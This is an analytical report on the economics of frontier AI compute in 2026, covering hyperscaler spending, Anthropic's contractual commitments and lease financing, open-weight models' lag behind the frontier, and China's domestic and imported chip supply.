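Google's parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion on revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Gerut reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). At that rate, a year's profit would pay OpenAI's planned 2026 compute bill three times over.

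But Alphabet also builds data centres for cloud customers and its own products. Its capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the quarter, 121% of the cash its operations brought in (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, was therefore minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion from share sales in June to help pay for the expansion. Gerut estimates its capital spending at about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027.

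Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter, though the company still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March. All these companies remain profitable because they pay for chips at once but spread the cost over several years in their accounts.

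In June, Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow only 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that this had happened by the end of October. On Epoch's trends, Alphabet's spending would have overtaken its cash flow in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year, but both did so three or four quarters sooner. Microsoft's is projected to do so last, in 2028.

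The hyperscalers can cover the gap with loans, share sales and leases, but investors are becoming less patient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after its October results, partly because search revenue had slowed, and Meta's fell 7%.

Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If that is right, growth in annual chip purchases after 2027 would have to come mostly from cheaper computing. But analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. Between January and July 2026, they raised their forecast for 2026 AI spending from about $485 billion to $730 billion.

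### OpenAI, SpaceX and the newcomers

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, about half of what it planned to spend on compute that year. Its revenue has probably grown since, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter.

OpenAI has also signed $730.4 billion of compute contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). This total includes every contract at face value, even those that only set an upper limit. OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much it would owe if its sales were lower than expected.

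SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, can use the rent it receives from Anthropic to help fund its AI work. The two companies have enlarged their deal since the spring, and according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), the rent should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. That is a rate of $37 billion a year, more than twice the original maximum. SpaceX has to pay for the chips and their power out of this rent, which could stop within months if Anthropic cancels.

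A newcomer would need about $8 billion a year to rent the 615,000 H100e that SpaceXAI, the smallest American frontier developer, had at the end of 2025. This assumes a price of $1.50 per H100e-hour, roughly what OpenAI pays. At that price, $1 billion rents about 76,000 H100e for a year, or 2% of what OpenAI probably used on average in 2026. Building is no easier to fund, since Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

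### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public. An amendment a week later added third-quarter figures. In the table, other costs are what remains of revenue after subtracting compute and the operating result.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
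|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Other costs | $5.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating result | $1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, Rijo reports. Without it, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Compute spending was 58% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second but far below the 160% in 2025.

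Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its public share offering in November. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year because it rents almost everything, so the risk lies mostly in its contracts.

### From $441 billion to $900.9 billion

The October filing left the total of Anthropic's commitments blank and gave several overlapping measures (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026), so reporters worked out their own totals. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gave the lowest, and Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) gave two more. The latest total comes from a second amendment on 10 November, covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch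 to 2045* (2026).

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | The non-cancellable 70% of seven contracts worth $630 billion | Tully |
| $475 billion | Cloud contracts, including $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI that Anthropic can cancel | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimate for TPUs arriving in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts plus chip leases | Kahn |
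| About $800 billion | A rounded figure for all compute commitments | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the first amendment | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the second amendment | EconoTimes |

The $900.9 billion figure is the most complete, though Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out the later TPUs, which the company expects to cost another $125–150 billion. Payments run until 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion from October 2026 to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, so its payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

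Anthropic could avoid more of this with some suppliers than with others. The terms below come from Zinner and from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Amount | Until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
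| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised to, it still has to pay the difference. Some of its power and data centre contracts run for 20 years and require it to pay uncapped fuel costs. Its chip leases from Broadcom run for only five years, so it will still be paying for the power long after it has replaced the chips.

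### How Broadcom's guarantee works

Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for five years, so it didn't need $34.5 billion of its own to get them. Epoch AI traced how the deal works. A company set up for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money from investors led by funds managed by Apollo, an American investment firm. It buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic, and uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it.

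If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes | Before B |
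| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Holders of the B debt get 8.5% because Broadcom does not cover their losses and they are repaid only after the other lenders. The gap of 2.75 percentage points reflects both risks, so the guarantee alone is worth at most that much, and probably less. On $24 billion, the gap comes to $660 million a year, which is small beside Anthropic's compute bill of nearly $40 billion. The guarantee probably matters more for bringing in lenders who would not otherwise lend to Anthropic.

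Google has made similar promises for five data centres. If Fluidstack, Anthropic's landlord, stops paying rent on them, Google will cover part of the lenders' losses. The sites' developers have borrowed $15.2 billion.

Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, at 9% interest, instead of cash rent for chips, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). The interest is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.3 billion in three years. Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic up to $35 billion more between them, but Google can hold back money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so that money may be unavailable when Anthropic needs it most.

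### Is money already the limit?

Epoch AI concluded in August that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and they arranged much of it before that revenue grew rapidly. Some were willing to lend $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same financing structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

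For the next year or so, Epoch is probably right. But 20 gigawatts would cost roughly $700 billion at the first deal's price, and it is far from certain that lenders will provide 20 times as much. The value of suppliers' guarantees also depends on the suppliers' own finances, and Alphabet now needs outside money itself. Anthropic's revenue grew more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, so its success at borrowing is weak evidence that a slower-growing developer could do the same.

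Another risk for lenders is that Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone are over 25 times as large.

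Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute purchases around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. Anthropic has signed most of its commitments since then, so its ability to pay in that scenario now depends on how much its forecasts have risen.

### How much revenue does a developer need?

A developer's revenue has to cover compute, its other costs and whatever profit its investors expect:

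revenue needed = compute bill ÷ (1 − other costs as a share of revenue − profit margin)

Anthropic's non-compute costs, excluding the donation charge, were about a third of its revenue in the third quarter. If that holds for other developers, each needs revenue of 1.5 times its compute bill to break even and almost 1.8 times to make a 10% margin.

| Yearly compute bill | Revenue to break even | Revenue for a 10% margin |
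|---|---|---|
| $40 billion (Anthropic's current rate) | $60 billion | $71 billion |
| $50 billion (OpenAI's plan for 2026) | $75 billion | $88 billion |
| $117 billion (Anthropic's average commitments, late 2027 to 2030) | $176 billion | $206 billion |
| $300 billion (a developer in 2030) | $450 billion | $530 billion |

The last row uses Matsuoka's base case, in which R&D compute would cost about $180 billion a year, and the assumption that R&D is 60% of all compute. A developer would then need about as much revenue as all of Alphabet has today.

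Anthropic is the only one of the five leading American developers whose AI revenue is clearly enough to break even. Its third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year, slightly too little for a 10% margin. However, it would fall just short of breaking even if other costs took 43% of revenue, as they did in the second quarter. OpenAI would need three times its February revenue to break even on its 2026 plan.

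Google DeepMind and Meta's lab don't publish separate accounts, but their parents' other businesses earn enough to cover a $50 billion bill. So three of the five can currently cover their costs, while OpenAI and probably SpaceXAI need money from investors. Microsoft and Amazon could also afford a frontier developer, but neither has a lab at that level, and both earn money by renting chips to frontier developers.

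This test is harsh on a growing company, because much of its compute bill goes to research for future models. Serving customers cost Anthropic only $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. A developer could fail the test and still have a very profitable product, but it would have to cut research to cover its costs from revenue, and it might not stay at the frontier for long.

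### If investment fell sharply

If investors stopped providing new money in 2027, Alphabet could still spend what its operations bring in, about $170 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, instead of the expected $300 billion. Meta would have to cut back too, but both could protect their AI labs by building less for others. OpenAI would be in much more trouble, because its February revenue would cover a compute bill of only about $17 billion, a third of its 2026 plan. SpaceXAI would depend on rent from Anthropic and on SpaceX's willingness to pay, and newcomers without revenue would probably drop out.

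Anthropic could continue operating for a while if its customers stayed. If its revenue fell by half and its other costs didn't change, the $131.9 billion it had in September would cover its commitments for about 20 months. After that, Broadcom might have to honour its guarantee, and it would be selling used chips at the same time as other struggling companies.

The number of American frontier developers would probably fall from five to two (Google and Meta) within a year or two, or to three if Anthropic's revenue held up. A government or a richer company might rescue one of the others. A collapse would also make competing cheaper, because the survivors would slow their spending and chip rents would fall. A few years later, companies that had kept their cash could replace some of the lost competitors.

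## Can a developer reach the frontier with fewer chips?

If better methods let developers with fewer chips keep up, chip supply is a poor guide to how many frontier developers there can be. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that this has already happened, and that pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, no longer gives the companies with the most computing power a lasting advantage. One of its main examples is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests at a reported training cost of under $6 million.

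R1 did take much less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts it at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of a very rough estimate for o1. But OpenAI reached that level of performance first. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts 130 days between the first closed model at R1's level and R1 itself. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found a longer delay. On its tests, DeepSeek caught up only with an update in May 2025, 8.5 months after OpenAI released the first version of o1.

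Open-weight models have become much more useful since then. Cloutier and colleagues write that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Open-weight developers have also been raising a lot of money, so they evidently don't expect clever methods alone to be enough. *The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay from the summer of 2026, reports over $7 billion for DeepSeek, $4 billion for Z.ai and $2 billion for Moonshot.

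### Three ways to save compute

A more efficient method helps a developer with fewer chips catch up only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders. If the method cuts everyone's compute needs to a third, a leader with ten times as much compute still has that advantage.

Better algorithms and training data mostly fail this test, because developers copy each other's ideas. DeepSeek's V3 model saves a lot of arithmetic by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but DeepSeek published the design, so anyone can copy it. Poorer developers also copy the leaders, and several had reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less compute. Anthropic reportedly reproduced the method in about two weeks, though Epoch AI has this only by word of mouth.

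Distillation helps followers more than the leader, which has no stronger competitor to learn from. It also takes little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The compute it saves is harder to estimate. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch guesses that distillation narrows a compute gap several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

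Distilled models also lose some of their teacher's ability, especially when they are much smaller. R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored 94% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 62% against R1's 72%, and the smallest student scored 34%. Training a model to carry out long tasks usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so the follower still needs chips for that.

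A developer can also skip pre-training by starting from someone else's open-weight model. In one scenario, Matsuoka assumes that reaching the previous frontier this way costs about a fortieth as much as a new frontier run, or roughly $40 million, and that the cost will fall towards $5 million by 2030. But the developer starts months behind the frontier and depends on others to keep publishing their models, and Alibaba already keeps its best ones closed.

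### How fast the compute needed for a fixed level falls

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year, but later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, gives even higher figures. It measured how fast the minimum compute used to reach a given test score fell. The median across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold.

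With so few models to compare, this method can produce badly wrong estimates. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year.

Comparing DeepSeek's V4-Pro with GPT-5 gives a more sensible figure. V4-Pro scored almost the same on Epoch's index 8.5 months later, with about a seventh of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 15-fold a year. However, the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative, and V4-Pro's developers could learn from everything released in between. If they used distillation, the figure also leaves out the compute that went into the teacher model. The compute needed to catch up can therefore fall much faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier.

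The cost of running models has fallen quickly as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score dropped 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing about 3-fold. Lower costs help a developer with few chips serve its users, but they benefit the leaders' users too.

### Last year's level and today's

Suppose a follower has one ninth of the leader's compute and the compute needed for a fixed level falls threefold a year. After one year the follower needs a third of what the leader used, and after two years a ninth. Other things equal, it is two years behind:

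lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

To match today's leader today, the follower would need methods nine times as efficient as the leader's own.

The two-year figure assumes that the follower's compute stays the same, which is unrealistic. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If the follower's compute grows as fast, staying at a ninth of the leader's, the follower gains 15-fold a year from chips and methods together. The lag is then log 9 ÷ log 15 years, or just under ten months. The table applies the same calculation to other shares.

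| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Lag if methods improve 3-fold a year and the follower's compute is fixed | Lag if methods improve 3-fold and both developers' compute grows 5-fold | Lag if methods improve 10-fold and both developers' compute grows 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 12 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| One fifth | 18 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| One ninth | 24 months | 10 months | 7 months |
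| One twentieth | 33 months | 13 months | 9 months |

In the last two columns, the follower keeps improving as fast as the leader but never catches up. If the follower's compute stops growing, it falls further behind.

The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some algorithmic advances help mainly at high compute, while others work at any scale. One experiment described by Epoch AI compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. These runs were tiny by today's standards, so the pattern may not hold at the frontier. If it does, the same discovery saves a larger proportion of compute for a developer with more chips.

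### How many months behind

The best open-weight models mostly come from Chinese developers with far less compute than the American leaders, so their lag is a rough test of the formula. Epoch AI measured the lag with its Capabilities Index. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro on a mix of public and private tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's results on hacking skills, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives further results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a result for visual reasoning, based on photos of furniture assembly.

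| What the tests measure | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, V4-Pro only | May 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Visual reasoning | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
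| General ability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |

The shortest lags probably understate how far behind the open models are. V4-Pro looked about as good as models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers can train for well-known public tests, and the leaders don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't measure the whole gap.

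Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag is also generous to open models. Epoch counts an open model as matching an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on an index where the frontier rises by 14 points a year, or almost seven months. A typical lag of five to eight months seems more realistic than three or four.

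Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up faster. They divide recent AI history into three eras and find that the time open models take to match the first closed model of an era has roughly halved with each new era, to about five or six months in the latest. Epoch found that the average lag rose slightly, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. Both findings can be right, because closed developers keep releasing models while open ones catch up to the first. OpenAI and Anthropic together now release a model every 51 days on average, or about three more in five months.

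A lag of five to eight months is shorter than the formula predicts for such small budgets. Z.ai and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, so each probably spent around a twentieth. Even if methods improve tenfold a year, a developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute should be nine months behind. If distillation made its compute three times as effective, the lag would be about six months, so Epoch's guess about distillation fits the evidence fairly well.

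### Why leaders keep most of their advantage

Grogan concludes that frontier ability no longer requires huge pre-training runs, because OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI roughly quadrupled its total compute that year. It put more work into later stages of training, and it could use any chips it saved for research or for serving customers.

Having few chips hurts a developer's research most, since final training runs take only a small part of R&D compute, even at followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so somebody has to run large experiments. Major advances such as reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips.

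Leaders can also make distillation harder. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and *The Warring States Period* reports that Anthropic's coding tool secretly transmitted users' time zones to help detect distillation. Anthropic could prevent it more effectively by selling its best models only to selected customers, or not selling them at all. But a developer with $40 billion a year in compute bills can't easily give up the revenue, so followers will probably keep some access for now.

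Automated research could widen the gap even if each developer's share of compute stays the same. A leader can run more AI research agents, build them on better models, and keep those models private while using them to develop the next generation. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Developers with more chips will benefit most if the agents' ideas need large experiments, but if the agents mainly discover tricks that need little compute, these will spread as earlier ones did.

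### Developers with many chips and weaker models

Meta's AI lab had about 57% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Yet in November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) scored its Muse Wonder model at 44 on the Intelligence Index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That score doesn't cover Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

How far Meta trails the leader depends heavily on the tests used. On an older version of the index, Meta's models rose from 43 in April to 54 in August, when the leader had 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). By early September, Muse Spark 1.3 had reached 61 on that version, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gives the same model only 37, below the median for comparable models.

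Grok 4 is an even clearer case. Epoch's speculative estimates suggest that xAI trained it with five to eight times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. Amazon also owns far more chips than any Chinese AI company, but Raschka found that Amazon's best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The Amazon case is weaker because the company may have given its lab only a few of those chips.

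Chips can't make up for poor data, a weak research team or a bad choice of method, at least not quickly. Meta hired many leading researchers in 2025, and its rapid progress on the older index suggests that money can fix some of these problems within a year or so. A count based on compute therefore shows how many developers could compete, but some of them won't succeed.

### The smallest competitive share

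How much compute a developer needs depends on how far behind it can be and still count as competitive. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest share for a chosen lag, assuming that everyone's compute grows fivefold a year:

| Longest acceptable lag | Share needed if methods improve 3-fold a year | Share needed if methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 51% | 38% |
| 6 months | 26% | 14% |
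| 12 months | 7% | 2% |

Six months is a reasonable limit, because a developer that far behind can still sell to customers who don't need the best model. The share needed for a six-month lag would be 32% if methods improve 2-fold a year and 6% if they improve 50-fold a year, the two ends of Epoch's range.

Comparing actual developers suggests a similar range. SpaceXAI had 35% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025 and ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index in both July and September 2026. Anthropic had 68% as much and ranked first. Z.ai spent perhaps a twentieth as much as Anthropic on compute in 2025. It was close to the leaders on public tests but probably more than six months behind on private ones.

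A defensible minimum is therefore between a tenth and a third of the leader's R&D compute, with a fifth as a middle value. If developers divide their compute between research and inference in similar proportions, the same shares apply to their total compute. Based on OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025, the minimum is 170,000 to 580,000 H100e. If OpenAI reaches 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, the minimum rises to between 0.7 and 2.3 million.

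The evidence for this range is weak. It comes from a handful of companies, the Chinese developers' total compute is mostly unknown, and the American figures are more than half a year older than the test scores. Nobody has tested the effect of cutting a developer's compute while keeping everything else the same. The bottom of the range also assumes that followers can learn from the leaders' models. If that access ended, or if the largest fleets began to benefit most from automated research, a third would be a safer minimum than a tenth.

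## How many developers can China's own chip supply sustain?

Chinese developers use both domestic and foreign chips. Huawei and about ten smaller Chinese companies design the domestic chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, makes most of their processors. Chinese developers import foreign chips with American permission, buy them from smugglers or rent them in data centres abroad. Nearly all of these foreign chips come from TSMC, so Chinese developers compete for them with everyone else.

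### Where the compute comes from

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, counted chips from every source around the start of 2026 and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the models that Chinese companies train and run, and also got 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only afterwards, but both methods involve so much guesswork that the match may be luck.

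The table starts from ChinaTalk's count but uses a higher estimate for smuggled chips, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It also adds rough estimates for 2026.

| Source | Held at the end of 2025 (H100e) | Added in 2026 (H100e) | Basis for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 700,000 | 880,000 | Epoch AI's model of Huawei's memory supply |
| Other Chinese designers | 200,000 | 250,000 | Same ratio to Huawei as before |
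| Permitted imports | 460,000 | 90,000 | Nvidia's reported sales |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 480,000 | Same amount as in 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 1,640,000 | Growth at the world's rate, 2.6 times a year |
| Total | 3.1 million | 3.3 million | |

The production estimate for Huawei is the best supported. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported the same figure for 2026. Nvidia will make about four times as many chips, but its chips are so much faster that Huawei's output in H100e is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

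AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000–30,000 each, that would be 80,000–96,000 chips. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official had told Congress earlier, in July, that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

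Epoch estimated that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two methods. In the first, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100e, and allowed for undetected smuggling. In the second, it multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales. Smuggling may have fallen in 2026 because the authorities broke up several large operations.

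The estimate for rented chips is the largest but also the weakest. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Many of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia, including at a large ByteDance and Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that developers can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems too pessimistic, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one data centre. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

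By these estimates, Chinese companies will own or rent about 6.4 million H100e at the end of 2026. If chips take four months to install, about 0.6 million of those will not be running yet. That leaves 5.8 million, of which 3.2 million are in China. If every input is near one end or the other of its range, the total could be under 3 million or as high as 10 million.

### Why Huawei can't make more

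ASML can't sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so SMIC has to print its finest circuits with older machines. It builds up each fine layer from several exposures, which takes longer and gives more chances for error. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more in the same area.

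The share of working dies also falls quickly as dies get larger. With 0.3 randomly placed defects per square centimetre, for example, 14% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 30% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Those are roughly the die sizes of Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and the newer Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 for this reason. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, whereas the 950 depends mainly on SMIC.

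Even with yields this low, SMIC could make enough processors. SemiAnalysis estimates that it can produce 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's Ascend chips need at most 20,000 a month. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 30% of them work and each chip uses two, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 5 million chips a year, more than three times what Huawei is making.

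Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch puts the stockpile that Chinese companies built up before the American controls at over 10 million stacks, and expects it to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary DRAM, is only starting to produce HBM. Epoch estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply enough HBM for 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips.

Even that may be too many. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. If Chinese makers supplied no HBM, Huawei's 2026 output would fall by about 120,000 H100e, or 14%.

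Huawei gets around the shortage by putting slower memory in half of its chips, the 950PR model. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for processing prompts rather than generating answers.

Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Other developers may have had more success. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

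### Huawei's plans to 2030

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. In September it brought the training version of the next chip forward by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). It has also put off selling AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout*, 2026).

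Epoch doubts that faster chips will close the gap. SMIC's process will hardly improve, so Huawei has to put larger dies, or more of them, in each package, which makes every failed package more costly. Even if Huawei succeeds, its 2028 chip will only come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024.

Production may hardly grow in 2027. The stockpiled memory went into 430,000 chips in 2026, or about 330,000 H100e. To replace them with Ascend 950s, CXMT and XMC would have to supply Huawei with nearly four times as much HBM as in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's monthly HBM wafers to grow from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 55,000 at the end of 2027. If it takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip, that growth would be only about enough to replace the chips made with stockpiled memory.

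Epoch estimates that Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If China produces 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100e that year. Other estimates put China's capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce Huawei's output to about 8–13 million H100e. Huawei also has to share the memory with Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers.

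### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100e in operation, about 7% as many as SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

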